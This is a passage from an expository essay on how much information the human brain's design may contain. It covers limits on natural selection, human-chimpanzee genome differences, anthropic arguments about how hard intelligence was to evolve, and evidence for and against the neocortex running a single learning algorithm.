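Hledík and colleagues confirmed the formula for weak selection in a simulated population of 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, where each good variant raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per site, at a cost of 0.0012. That is about 71,000 bits per unit of cost, close to the 74,000 the formula predicts. Very strong selection would have maintained about 1,400 bits per unit of cost. In a larger simulation, the advantage of weak selection shrank when the total cost reached about 0.1, because selection at one site disturbed selection at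 others. Without recombination, the population kept less information at every cost.

Weakly selected sites could still be useless for building a brain if the information were spread across the population, with no single genome holding much of it. Watkins (2008), in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, rules this out with a thought experiment. Alice is in prison and can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. For many generations, she chooses which flies mate. She then releases them, and Bob catches one and reads its genome. The longest message she can send measures how much information selection can put into one individual.

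If every site has to be right, Watkins finds that Alice can send at most about ln 2/μ bits, as in the chemist Manfred Eigen's theory of how long the earliest organisms' genomes could have been. With sexual reproduction, she can send about 0.1/μ² bits by making each site only slightly more likely to have the variant she wants. This requires at least 1/(4μ) flies, which is 25 million at a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, and a genome far longer than any animal's. Watkins doesn't know whether such diffuse codes would evolve by themselves. Without sex, the limit is about log N/μ, so even a huge population helps very little.

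In *Drake's rule as a consequence of approaching channel capacity*, Shadrin and Parkhomchuk (2014) argue that real genomes are close to their limit. They point out that the number of functional mutations per genome per generation is roughly the same throughout a phylum, even though genome sizes and populations differ greatly. We would expect this if functional DNA could grow only until it reached about 1/μ bases. But the amount of functional DNA could also affect the mutation rate. A species with more functional DNA suffers more from copying errors, so selection favors more accurate copying, which would also keep the number of mutations steady.

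### What is left as evidence for a simple brain

Worden's figure of 10 million bits for an animal brain assumes that natural selection adds at most one bit of design per generation, a limit that sexual species can exceed. It also depends on the share of those bits that he assigned to the brain, which he chose for illustration. The brain's design may be that small, but the speed of evolution doesn't require it to be.

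The count of functional DNA may miss information maintained by weak selection. Hledík and colleagues note that DNA without detectable selection could hold considerable information in total. If each of the 2.9 billion bases outside the functional 8.2% held a tenth of a bit, they would add 36 megabytes to the estimate of 63 megabytes. Nobody knows whether they hold that much, or whether any of it concerns the brain.

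Two other considerations reduce the count. Some functional bases hold less than two bits, as Graur's indifferent DNA shows. Also, in Peck and Waxman's model with maximal interactions, any change to the final genome does harm, so every site looks functional, even though selection has changed only 17 of the five million sites and the rest of the sequence is as random as it was at the start. Counting two bits per site would attribute 10 million bits to selection, when nearly all of them came from chance.

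Peck and Waxman propose to measure the information differently. If there are Ω possible genomes and Q of them are at least as fit as the one in question, the information is log₂(Ω/Q), to within four bits. That is also about how many bits an engineer would need to pick out a genome that works at least as well. Calculating it requires knowing the fitness of an astronomical number of genomes, so no one has a figure for humans. The human figure could be far below 500 million bits.

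Kimura's estimate of 100 million bits since the Cambrian is a fifth of the 500 million bits in functional DNA, which is fairly close for two such different methods. This agreement is evidence against a design of billions of bits, but only weak evidence, because Kimura guessed how often species replace a gene variant.

The limit of ln 2/μ holds for any part of the design where a single error is fatal. Even if harmful mutations removed half of every generation, selection could keep only about 69 million bits of this kind, or some 217,000 lines of code, for the whole body. If Worden were right that a brain fails when one detail is wrong, its design would have to fit within that limit. But much of the design must tolerate errors, and so escape the limit, because about 6 to 12 of each person's 70 to 150 new mutations should fall in functional DNA, and nearly everyone can still learn.

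## What the evolution of human intelligence shows about its simplicity

The general limits on natural selection allow a brain design of hundreds of millions of bits. Two arguments for a tighter limit are based on the history of human intelligence. The first is that humans diverged from chimpanzees so recently that whatever makes humans generally intelligent must be a small addition. The second is that evolution searches blindly, so anything it found must be easy to find.

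### Nielsen's calculation and the complete ape genomes

In Neural Networks and Deep Learning, Nielsen estimates how much information separates human DNA from chimpanzee DNA. The two differ at about 125 million of roughly 3 billion bases, which is 250 million bits at two bits a base. Nobody knows how much of this concerns the brain, so he assumes for the sake of argument that half of it does, or 125 million bits. English text holds about one bit per letter, so that is equivalent to about 25 million words, or 30 copies of the King James Bible. Nielsen thinks a group of specialists could perhaps understand that much between them.

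His total matches the draft chimpanzee genome of 2005, which differs from the human genome by about 35 million single-base substitutions, plus insertions and deletions covering about 90 million bases. But two bits per base is too low for substitutions and too high for long deletions. A program that turns a chimpanzee genome into a human one needs the position of each substitution as well as the new base. With 35 million substitutions over 3 billion bases, each position takes about 7.9 bits and each new base about 1.6, so the substitutions alone take about 330 million bits. A deletion of 10,000 bases takes only a position and a length.

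The estimated number of differing bases has also grown. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly complete genomes for six ape species, including repetitive regions that earlier projects had left out. It found that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome has no simple one-to-one match in another species. The range covers all the apes compared and partly reflects how hard repetitive DNA is to align. Even 12.5% of the human genome is about 390 million bases, so Nielsen's method would now assign about 390 million bits to the brain, three times his figure.

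Most of the increase probably has nothing to do with the brain. Much of the hard-to-match DNA is repetitive material near the middles and ends of chromosomes, and Yoo and colleagues found counterparts for at least 99% of human genes in the other apes. Some of the differences are between individual humans rather than between species. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans* aligns eight human sequences with twelve from other apes, to separate the differences that distinguish humans from those that vary among them. If people carry different bases at the same position and can all learn, general intelligence can't depend on having a particular base there.

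A better estimate would count only functional DNA and only the changes on the human side. If the 35 million substitutions fell evenly across the genome, about 2.9 million would be in the functional 8.2%, and about half of those would have arisen in human ancestors. Listing these 1.4 million changes takes about 15 million bits, or 1.9 megabytes. That is equivalent to about 47,000 lines of code, and it covers changes to the whole body. This rough estimate is too low in that it leaves out insertions, deletions and duplicated genes, but too high in that it ignores selection, which has kept many substitutions out of functional DNA. Nielsen's 125 million bits could well be a large overestimate, as he acknowledges.

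### Deutsch's single idea

The physicist David Deutsch drew a bolder conclusion in his essay "Creative Blocks" (*Aeon*, 2012). He defines general intelligence as the ability to create new explanations by making guesses and criticizing them. He thinks apes lack this ability completely, and that they learn useful behaviors from one another without understanding what the behaviors are for. Since humans have it and apes don't, Deutsch argues, the information for it must be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He finds it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough".

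But those differences only specify how to turn an ape into a human. In terms of description length,

K(human) ≤ K(ape) + K(human given ape) + a small term for joining the two

where K(human given ape) is the length of the shortest program that produces the human design when it receives the ape design as input. Deutsch has a good case that this quantity is small. A programmer starting from nothing needs the ape design as well, and nobody has written that.

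Deutsch could reply that the ability to create explanations doesn't depend on the rest of an ape's brain, so its entire design is in the new DNA. He would need a separate argument for that, because a small change can complete a mechanism whose other parts already exist. Correcting one character can make a broken program of a million lines run, but the working program is still a million lines long. A few million bits could also equally be thousands of unrelated adjustments rather than one idea.

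### Yudkowsky's cake and icing

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses human evolution to estimate how quickly an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky attributes most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms, although human brains are also about four times as large. He argues that if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce human intelligence, evolution would have needed much less time, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection.

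Yudkowsky also treats the growth of the brain as evidence of better algorithms. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so an algorithm that did the same work with fewer neurons could have led to smaller brains that used less energy. Brains grew instead, so he infers that some of the improvements in algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable.

Yet a human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, with a bigger prefrontal cortex and hardly any new large-scale anatomy. Yudkowsky's explanation is that complex machinery has to evolve in sequence. If gene B helps only when gene A is present, selection can't favor B much until A is common. A variant that raises fitness by a fraction s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N, so an advantage of 3% takes 875 generations in a population of 500,000. Six million years contain about 300,000 human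 generations, enough for a chain of roughly 340 such steps, not counting the wait for each mutation. Many chains can advance at once, so this limits the total number of bits less severely than Worden's speed limit would, but it makes a wholly new organ of interdependent parts unlikely.

Yudkowsky compares chimpanzee intelligence to a cake and human intelligence to the icing on it. His conclusion is more modest than Deutsch's and easier to defend. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build the equivalent of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. This prediction concerns only the last step, so it can be true even if chimpanzee intelligence is enormously complicated. It also assumes that the engineers' system works somewhat like a *Homo erectus* brain. If they matched its performance by an unrelated method, as chess programs match human players, reaching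 *Homo sapiens* might still take a long time.

### Size, culture and redirected genes

The genetic addition need not be an algorithm. Nielsen concedes that the key to intelligence may be mostly in what humans share with chimpanzees, which would make the human brain a minor upgrade of an ape brain. He guesses otherwise, but admits he has no compelling argument. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reported in 2009 that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, which fits the idea of an enlarged ape brain. Yudkowsky's objection that enlargement alone would have happened sooner is reasonable but not decisive, because large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, so they may not have been an advantage until our ancestors had better food or cleverer rivals. If enlargement was enough, the addition could be little more than a few changes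 to how long brain cells keep dividing, and apes would already have had the learning algorithm.

Culture and language could also account for much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Humans went to the Moon, which no single human brain could have managed. Yudkowsky raises this objection to his own view, noting that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn, so our ancestors may have made a one-time gain when knowledge began to accumulate. He counters that chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Both points may be right, since a species needs a suitable brain before it can build up a culture.

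A 2007 experiment supports the cultural explanation. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but far better on those involving communication and learning from others. The children still had most of their mental development ahead, so the experiment can't show how their minds would have developed without a culture to learn from. But if social learning explains the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence, the genetic addition may be little more than a means of absorbing culture.

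Small genetic changes can also redirect existing machinery. Yoo and colleagues mention several human-specific genes that researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex, including *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*. These arose as copies of older genes. Specifying a copy takes fewer than 100 bits, however long the gene is, because its start, end and destination are each one of 3 billion positions in the genome. In 2020, Michael Heide and colleagues put another such gene, *ARHGAP11B*, into marmoset fetuses, and the animals' neocortex grew larger and more folded. The team ended the experiment before birth, so nobody knows whether those marmosets would have been more intelligent.

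All of these explanations, and Yudkowsky's, imply that humans added little to the ape brain. The recent split from chimpanzees is therefore good evidence that the design of a human brain is only a little longer than that of an ape's, but it is no evidence that the ape's design is short.

### What a blind search can find

The other historical argument covers all of brain evolution, including the evolution of ape brains. It relies on natural selection being a poor way to design things. Yudkowsky notes that a mutation with an advantage of s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the population, so even a mutation with a 3% advantage usually disappears. He asks readers to imagine that every 2% improvement to car engines since the Model T had only a 4% chance of catching on and took a thousand generations to do so.

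Evolution also can't aim for a design whose intermediate stages are useless. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient, but they have evolved only a handful of times, for example in ATP synthase, a molecule that helps supply cells with energy. A human engineer can picture the finished wheel and work towards it. Yudkowsky therefore expects engineers to find each stage of building an intelligence easier than evolution did, although evolution has a long head start.

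Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, discuss versions of this argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. Therefore human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution to produce.
3. Therefore it is not extremely hard for engineers to produce.
4. Therefore engineers will probably produce it before long.

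Shulman and Bostrom point out that the third step needs independent support, because it assumes that engineers are good at finding what evolution found. Some people propose that engineers rerun evolution on computers, but this could require a prohibitive amount of computation.

Even if every step of the argument holds, it supports only the claim that evolution could readily find intelligence, and a design that is easy to find need not be short. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Each extra bit in a design doubles the number of random attempts needed to find it, so that many attempts would find a design of only about 100 to 133 bits. A brain surely takes more, so it must have evolved in useful steps, like the sense organ in Worden's example. A series of such steps can lead to a design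 of any length if each improvement is small.

### The selection effect

Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, everyone who wondered about it would live on a planet where it evolved. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. It weakens the inference from "evolution produced intelligence" to "intelligence was not extremely hard to produce", but how much depends on an unsettled question about probability.

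They illustrate the question with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows all this discovers that their room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers of their kind. Heads and tails are equally likely before anyone looks at a room number. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% are, so for someone who finds they are in one of those rooms, the probability of heads rises to 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should favor hypotheses on which more observers exist. That makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads at the start, and learning that the room is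 one of the first ten brings the odds back to even.

The same reasoning applies to evolved intelligent beings as to the people in rooms. All such beings will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether that was easy or nearly impossible, so under the Self-Sampling Assumption this is no evidence either way. The Self-Indication Assumption favors easy evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because easy evolution produces that many times more observers.

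This assumption would rescue the argument, but it has serious drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us should be certain that it exists. It is safer to ask what evidence remains if we don't count the mere existence of humans as evidence.

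### When the hard steps happened

Some of the evidence comes from the dates of evolutionary changes. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that the evolution of intelligence might include "hard steps", changes that would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. Hanson later compared them to locks that burglars have one hour to open by trial and error. We hear only from the burglars who open every lock. Among them, a lock that normally takes a million years takes about as long as one that normally takes ten hours, because both had to open within the hour. On planets where intelligence evolves, the hard steps should likewise be spread roughly evenly over the available time, however difficult each one was.

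The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth has used about 80% of its habitable period, if the expanding Sun makes it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. With seven hard steps, 21% (0.8⁷) of the planets that complete them all would do so this early, matching the figure Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson. With twenty steps it would be about 1%, and with a hundred about two in ten billion. A history with hundreds of hard steps is therefore very hard to reconcile with how early intelligence evolved on Earth.

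The dates also make hard steps unlikely late in the evolution of human intelligence. If there were seven hard steps, the average gap between them would be about 700 million years, and any particular gap would have less than a 1% chance of being as short as six million years. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has happened since humans split from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thinks the time since *Australopithecus* is too short for even one, and that one is unlikely in the fifty million years since our ancestors were about as intelligent as mice. The origin of life and the first complex cells are better candidates, and AI engineers don't have to reproduce them.

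Carter himself used the timing to argue that intelligence is rare. Intelligence took about as long to evolve as Earth stays habitable, and he thought this coincidence would be most likely if intelligence usually takes far longer. He may be right even if the evolutionary steps of the last few hundred million years were easy. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a kind of luck that we couldn't detect from the dates. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that can't develop into human-level intelligence and that keeps better forms from getting started. Earth might have been lucky to get a form that could.

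### Intelligence outside the human line

Observers are bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but they might not find it on other branches of the evolutionary tree. Shulman and Bostrom therefore give weight to animals that became intelligent separately. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. The human line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognize themselves in mirrors.

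Complex learning was therefore probably not a rare accident once nervous systems existed. But what all these animals inherited from their common ancestor may have been extraordinarily lucky. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, but they all use proteins called opsins and share control genes, such as *PAX6*, that existed before any of these eyes. In his slides on the subject, Shulman lists three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, there is a hard step between crows and humans, or the ancestral brain happened to be unusually easy to extend.

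Humans are the only species known to have human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence for a hard evolutionary step between crow-level and human-level intelligence, because the first species to get that far may prevent others from following. Humans are already the dominant tool-users and have outlived every other hominin. Crows and octopuses may also use methods that would never scale up to human intelligence, much as a chess program can't be extended to handle everything else.

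Two studies from 2025 help distinguish what birds and mammals inherited from what they evolved separately. Fernando García-Moreno's group compared developing forebrains in chickens, geckos and mice. The adult circuits that process sight and sound are similar in birds and mammals, but their neurons form in different places and at different times in the embryo, which suggests that the circuits evolved independently. Henrik Kaessmann's group compared gene activity in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons, which quiet other neurons, were similar in chickens and mammals, but many of the excitatory neurons had diverged. Birds and mammals therefore inherited some of the same kinds of neurons but seem to have evolved their circuits separately.

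If bird and primate brains learn in the same way, evolution has arrived at one learning algorithm more than once, which would be more likely if the algorithm were simple. Otherwise, there are several ways to build a capable learner, and each could be complicated. Nobody knows the learning algorithm of a crow or a monkey well enough to compare them.

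## Whether the neocortex runs one learning algorithm

The human neocortex is a sheet of tissue two to four millimeters thick, which anatomists divide into areas. Some areas deal mainly with vision, hearing, touch or movement, while others take part in language and planning. Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that all these areas run roughly the same learning algorithm. If it is true, the genome has to describe that algorithm only once.

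People who call the cortex uniform may mean any of three claims:

- The areas have similar anatomy, with the same kinds of cells in much the same arrangement.
- The areas perform similar computations, and do different jobs because they have different inputs and outputs.
- The learning algorithm of the cortex is sufficient for general intelligence.

Similar anatomy doesn't prove similar computation, since two computer chips can have equally dense transistors and do different calculations. Kurzweil's argument from repeated modules therefore works only if the modules also compute in similar ways. Even if they do, their algorithm may not be enough for general intelligence, because the cortex may rely on parts of the brain that work in other ways.

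### From Mountcastle to Byrnes

In 1957 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle found that vertically stacked neurons in the touch area of a cat's cortex respond to the same kind of touch on roughly the same patch of skin. He called such a group a column. In 1978 he proposed that small modules like these do qualitatively similar processing throughout the neocortex. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes his conclusion that there is "nothing intrinsically motor" about the motor cortex, nor anything inherently sensory about the sensory cortex. On this view, the motor cortex controls muscles because of where its nerve fibers go.

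Mountcastle added that his idea was unrelated to equipotentiality, the psychologist Karl Lashley's view that one part of the cortex can replace another. Two areas could run the same algorithm and still be unable to replace each other, because each has its own connections to the rest of the brain. Some later writers overlooked this distinction.

Jeff Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot and then founded a company to study the brain, popularized the proposal in *On Intelligence* (2004). He called Mountcastle's paper the Rosetta stone of neuroscience and argued that every part of the cortex learns to predict its input. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher, taught the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis in his popular online course in 2011. In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued that a single algorithm could extract all knowledge from data. The uniformity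 of the cortex was only one of his arguments, so his claim could still be true even if the cortex turned out to be varied.

On LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argued in 2015 that the brain is a universal learning machine whose specialized modules mostly develop through learning, and Alex Zhu reviewed the case for uniformity in 2020. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has developed the idea in the most detail. Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, describes the neocortex as general-purpose tissue that processes visual information if it receives it and controls movement if it connects to motor pathways. The uniformity isn't strict, in his view, because the algorithm's settings differ from place to place and the genome supplies a rough wiring diagram between areas. So he expects that visual tissue could control muscles, but not quite as well as the motor cortex does.

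### Counting neurons under the surface

Much of the anatomical evidence consists of neuron counts. In *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980) cut slices 25 micrometers thick and counted every neuron in a strip 30 micrometers wide, from the surface of the cortex down to the white matter. They sampled six areas in mice, rats, cats, macaques and humans. Almost everywhere, a strip held about 110 neurons, even though the thickness of the cortex varies between areas. The macaque averages were 110.2 in the motor cortex, 109.4 in the touch cortex and 112.0 in the frontal cortex. The exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, which had about 268 neurons per strip in macaques and 259 in humans.

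Other researchers disputed these counts for decades. Carlo and Stevens (2013), in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, repeated the study with modern sampling methods and confirmed its result. But Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex*, had already found that the number of neurons under a square millimeter of cortical surface varies threefold across nine primate species and the tree shrew, a close relative of primates. Later counts widened the range. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives averages of 10,752 neurons per square millimeter for the elephant, 80,064 for humans and 122,998 for the squirrel monkey.

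The two sides disagree less about humans than about other animals. Rockel and colleagues found that human tissue shrank by 18% in each direction during preparation. Corrected for that shrinkage, their human counts outside the visual cortex come to about 93,000 neurons per square millimeter, fairly close to 80,064. Neither they nor Carlo and Stevens examined elephants. Both groups also counted small samples from chosen sites, whereas the elephant study compares averages for the entire cortex.

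Neuron numbers also vary within a single brain. This variation is more relevant to the one-algorithm hypothesis, which doesn't require different species, such as elephants and monkeys, to match. In mice, differences in surface area account for only about 54% of the variation in how many neurons a cortical area has, according to *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* divides human gray matter into two zones with different distributions of neurons.

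These counts matter less to whether the neocortex runs one learning algorithm than the long dispute over them suggests. A programmer can double the number of units in a layer of an artificial neural network without changing the learning algorithm. Neuron counts could likewise vary across the cortex even if every area computes in the same way, and equal counts wouldn't show what the neurons compute.

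### Columns, layers and cell types

The column may not be a functional unit of the cortex. In a 2005 review, *The cortical column: a structure without a function*, the neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams wrote that nobody had found out what columns are for, half a century after Mountcastle discovered them. One of their main examples was ocular dominance columns, stripes of visual cortex in which neurons respond more strongly to one eye. Some squirrel monkeys have clear stripes and others have hardly any, with no known difference in how well they see. A participant in *Confusing cortical columns*, a discussion on the forum of Hawkins's company Numenta, had read such critiques and was not convinced by them. That reaction is defensible if the hypothesis is about the algorithm, which could run in a continuous sheet of cortex without separate columns. But the critiques remove one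 reason to believe the hypothesis, which was that the cortex seemed to consist of separate copies of a single circuit.

Areas also differ in their layers, and García Cabezas (2019), in *The Structural Model*, describes gradients along which the layers become more numerous and more distinct. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans* notes that in macaques and marmosets, the pyramidal cells of the third layer have simple branches in the primary visual cortex and increasingly complex ones in visual areas further forward. It concludes that recent work doesn't support the idea of a standard minicolumn, a narrow cylinder of cells with the same parts and connections everywhere.

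Byrnes takes the smoothness of these changes as evidence for a single algorithm. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), he points out that nobody could turn a sorting program into a solver of logic problems through small changes that each left a useful program. But a programmer can gradually shrink parts of a neural network until they vanish, and the network will work at every stage. Gradual differences between areas therefore look more like changes of settings than changes of algorithm. The inference is reasonable, but settings can matter a great deal, and two areas with different algorithms might still share a gradient in layer thickness.

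In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute sorted about 24,000 cells from two distant areas of the mouse cortex into 133 types, based on the gene activity in each cell. The two areas shared nearly all the types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron, which carry signals from one area to another, occurred in only one of them. In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues made a similar comparison of eight areas of the human cortex and found the same 24 broad classes of cell in all of them. The proportions of the excitatory classes varied substantially between areas, and the primary visual cortex had some specialized inhibitory neurons of its own.

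The atlases suggest a common plan with local modifications, but they can't show whether a given modification changes the algorithm. Some of the differences among excitatory neurons may only reflect where their fibers go, and we would expect those differences even if the whole neocortex ran one algorithm.

### The rewired ferrets

Evidence about computation has to come from giving an area unusual input. The best-known experiments are from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) operated on one-day-old ferrets. They removed the superior colliculus, a visual center that receives many fibers from the eyes. They also cut off the usual input to the auditory part of the thalamus, the structure that relays signals from the senses to the cortex. Fibers from the eyes then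 grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals to the auditory cortex through connections the team had left intact.

Neurons in a normal visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. Those that prefer the same angle form patches, and the patches meet at points called pinwheel centers. Once the ferrets had grown up, Sharma and colleagues showed them striped patterns and recorded which parts of the auditory cortex became active. A map of angles had formed there too. Single neurons were as selective as those in a normal visual cortex, but the patches were larger and less regular, with 1.1 pinwheel centers per square millimeter instead of 4.5. The auditory cortex of two ordinary ferrets didn't respond to the stripes.

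The wiring within the auditory cortex had also changed. The team injected a tracer that travels along nerve fibers. It marked about 12 separate patches of connected cells in the rewired cortex, about 12 in a normal visual cortex and 4 in a normal auditory cortex. Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex still had "less graceful organization" than a visual one.

In a companion study, the group rewired one side of the brain in ferrets and trained them to respond differently to lights and sounds. When lights then appeared in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered, the ferrets responded to them as lights, not as sounds. They still did so after the group destroyed the visual part of the thalamus on that side. When the group destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped responding to the lights but still responded to sounds. The ferrets could also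 use the rewired pathway to tell finer stripes from coarser ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

These results show that much of what makes the visual cortex visual comes from its input. The genome doesn't need separate instructions for the map of angles. The map in the auditory tissue may be untidy because that tissue has different innate settings, but its input also differed, because most of it came from a class of retinal cells that contributes little to the normal visual cortex.

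A map of angles is also fairly easy to learn. In 1973 Christoph von der Malsburg simulated a small network with a simple rule for strengthening connections, and the cells organized themselves into patches that preferred similar angles. Many other simple rules produce such maps. The ferret experiments therefore make it likely that the auditory and visual cortex share some basic learning rules, but those rules may be a small part of what human areas for language or planning need.

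### Transplants and blindness

Researchers have also moved pieces of cortex instead of redirecting fibers. In 1991 Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary transplanted visual cortex from rat embryos into the touch cortex of newborn rats. A rat's touch cortex normally contains "barrels", clusters of cells that each serve one whisker. Barrels formed in the transplanted visual tissue. Transplants can also acquire the long-distance connections of their new location. In 1989 O'Leary and Brent Stanfield had found that visual cortex moved to a motor region kept fibers to the spinal cord that it would normally have lost.

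The flexibility has limits. Also in 1991, Mary Barbe and Pat Levitt moved tissue from the limbic cortex, which is involved in emotion and memory, into the touch and motor region. Tissue they moved very early in development took on the character of its new surroundings, but tissue from embryos about two days older kept making a protein typical of limbic cortex. Some differences between areas therefore exist before any sensory input arrives. All these experiments examined anatomy and chemistry, so they are weaker evidence about computation than the ferrets' behavior is.

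For humans, the closest equivalent is blindness from birth, which deprives more than a third of the cortex of its usual input. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two explanations of how this part of the cortex changes. The first is that each area keeps its task but uses another sense. For example, an area that normally detects moving objects by sight responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people. The second is that the young cortex is "cognitively pluripotent", meaning that an area can take on functions quite unlike its usual one.

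The most striking evidence for pluripotency comes from language. In people born blind, the visual cortex responds to speech, and more strongly when the grammar is more complex. Blind people with stronger responses tend to do better on grammar tasks. Their visual cortex also becomes more active as arithmetic problems get harder. Xiao and colleagues note that such responses are often stronger in people blind from birth than in those who lost their sight as adults. If visual tissue does process grammar, similar computation extends well beyond the senses. But activity in a brain area during a task doesn't prove that the area contributes to the task.

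### The critique by Makin and Krakauer

Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) that neuroscientists have misread most of this evidence. They count an area as having taken on a new function only if it receives a new kind of input and performs a computation that it doesn't perform in a normal brain, and the result affects behavior. They find no case that meets all three conditions, and conclude that reorganization of this kind doesn't happen at any age.

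They accept that the ferrets came close, because the input, though artificial, was new, and so was the map of angles. But they object that the animals only had to detect a light, which doesn't require neurons that prefer particular angles. The auditory cortex may have applied its ordinary ability to detect signals to a new source. This objection seems to understate the result, since the ferrets could also distinguish patterns of stripes, but nobody showed that they used the map of angles to do it.

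Makin and Krakauer are more persuasive about blindness. In one experiment, disrupting the visual cortex of blind people with magnetic pulses doubled their errors in reading Braille. But pulses over the visual cortex impaired reading more than pulses over the part of the cortex that handles touch from the reading hand, which is odd if the visual cortex was only helping to process touch. They also impair tasks that depend on word meanings, so the errors may not have come from a problem with touch at all. The effects of a pulse can also spread to other areas. Many of the visual cortex's responses to sound and touch in blind people occur in areas that may respond to several senses in sighted people, so blindness may strengthen connections that already exist.

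Xiao and colleagues accept the three conditions as a reasonable strict standard, but they doubt that stronger existing connections can explain why the visual cortex responds to grammar and to the difficulty of a problem. They also say they use "reorganization" without assuming that an area has acquired a new computation.

Brain damage in infancy provides another test. If areas were interchangeable, a newborn who lost one should recover well, because the rest of the cortex has hardly begun to specialize. But Makin and Krakauer report that most people who have a stroke around the time of birth have lifelong disabilities. Language is a partial exception, since some children who lose the usual language areas on the left go on to speak normally. But they use the matching areas on the right, which already take part in language in healthy people.

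This is strong evidence against Lashley's idea that areas can replace one another, but much weaker evidence against Mountcastle's, because an area without the right connections could not take over another area's job even if it ran the right algorithm. Makin and Krakauer's explanation of the ferret results is a limited form of cortical uniformity. They cite the original researchers' suggestion that primary sensory areas perform "similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality", and they think the rewiring worked because auditory and visual cortex were already alike. They leave open whether it would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which lacks some of the features that the primary sensory areas share. Trying it there would be a much harder test of uniformity than the ferret experiments were.

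### Ten computations or one

In *The Atoms of Neural Computation*, published in *Science* in 2014, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, with Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean, rejected the idea of a single cortical algorithm. They proposed that the cortex has a varied set of basic computations, somewhat like a computer processor's instruction set, and that different areas combine them in different ways. An accompanying document listed ten candidates, including recognizing things quickly, holding information in working memory, choosing actions, putting events in order, routing information, and "variable binding", or attaching a particular value to a placeholder, as when a listener works out who is the subject of a sentence.

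Byrnes went through the list in 2020 and argued that one algorithm could account for all ten. His algorithm builds models that predict their inputs and one another, and it can combine compatible models, such as "purple" and "jar" into "purple jar". He suggested that working memory consists of active models fading slowly instead of switching off at once. To explain variable binding, he used the sentence "You jump". A model of "you" predicts a noun, a model of "jump" predicts a verb, and a third model predicts a noun followed by a verb, so the three combine into a model of the sentence.

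These answers are sketches. Byrnes admitted that nobody knew the details of the algorithm, and that speculating about complicated algorithms without programming them easily leads to mistakes. He has since added a warning that the post contains errors and confusions. In his account, at least one item on the list, choosing actions, requires the basal ganglia as well as the cortex. He thinks these structures, which lie beneath the cortex, learn which cortical patterns lead to reward.

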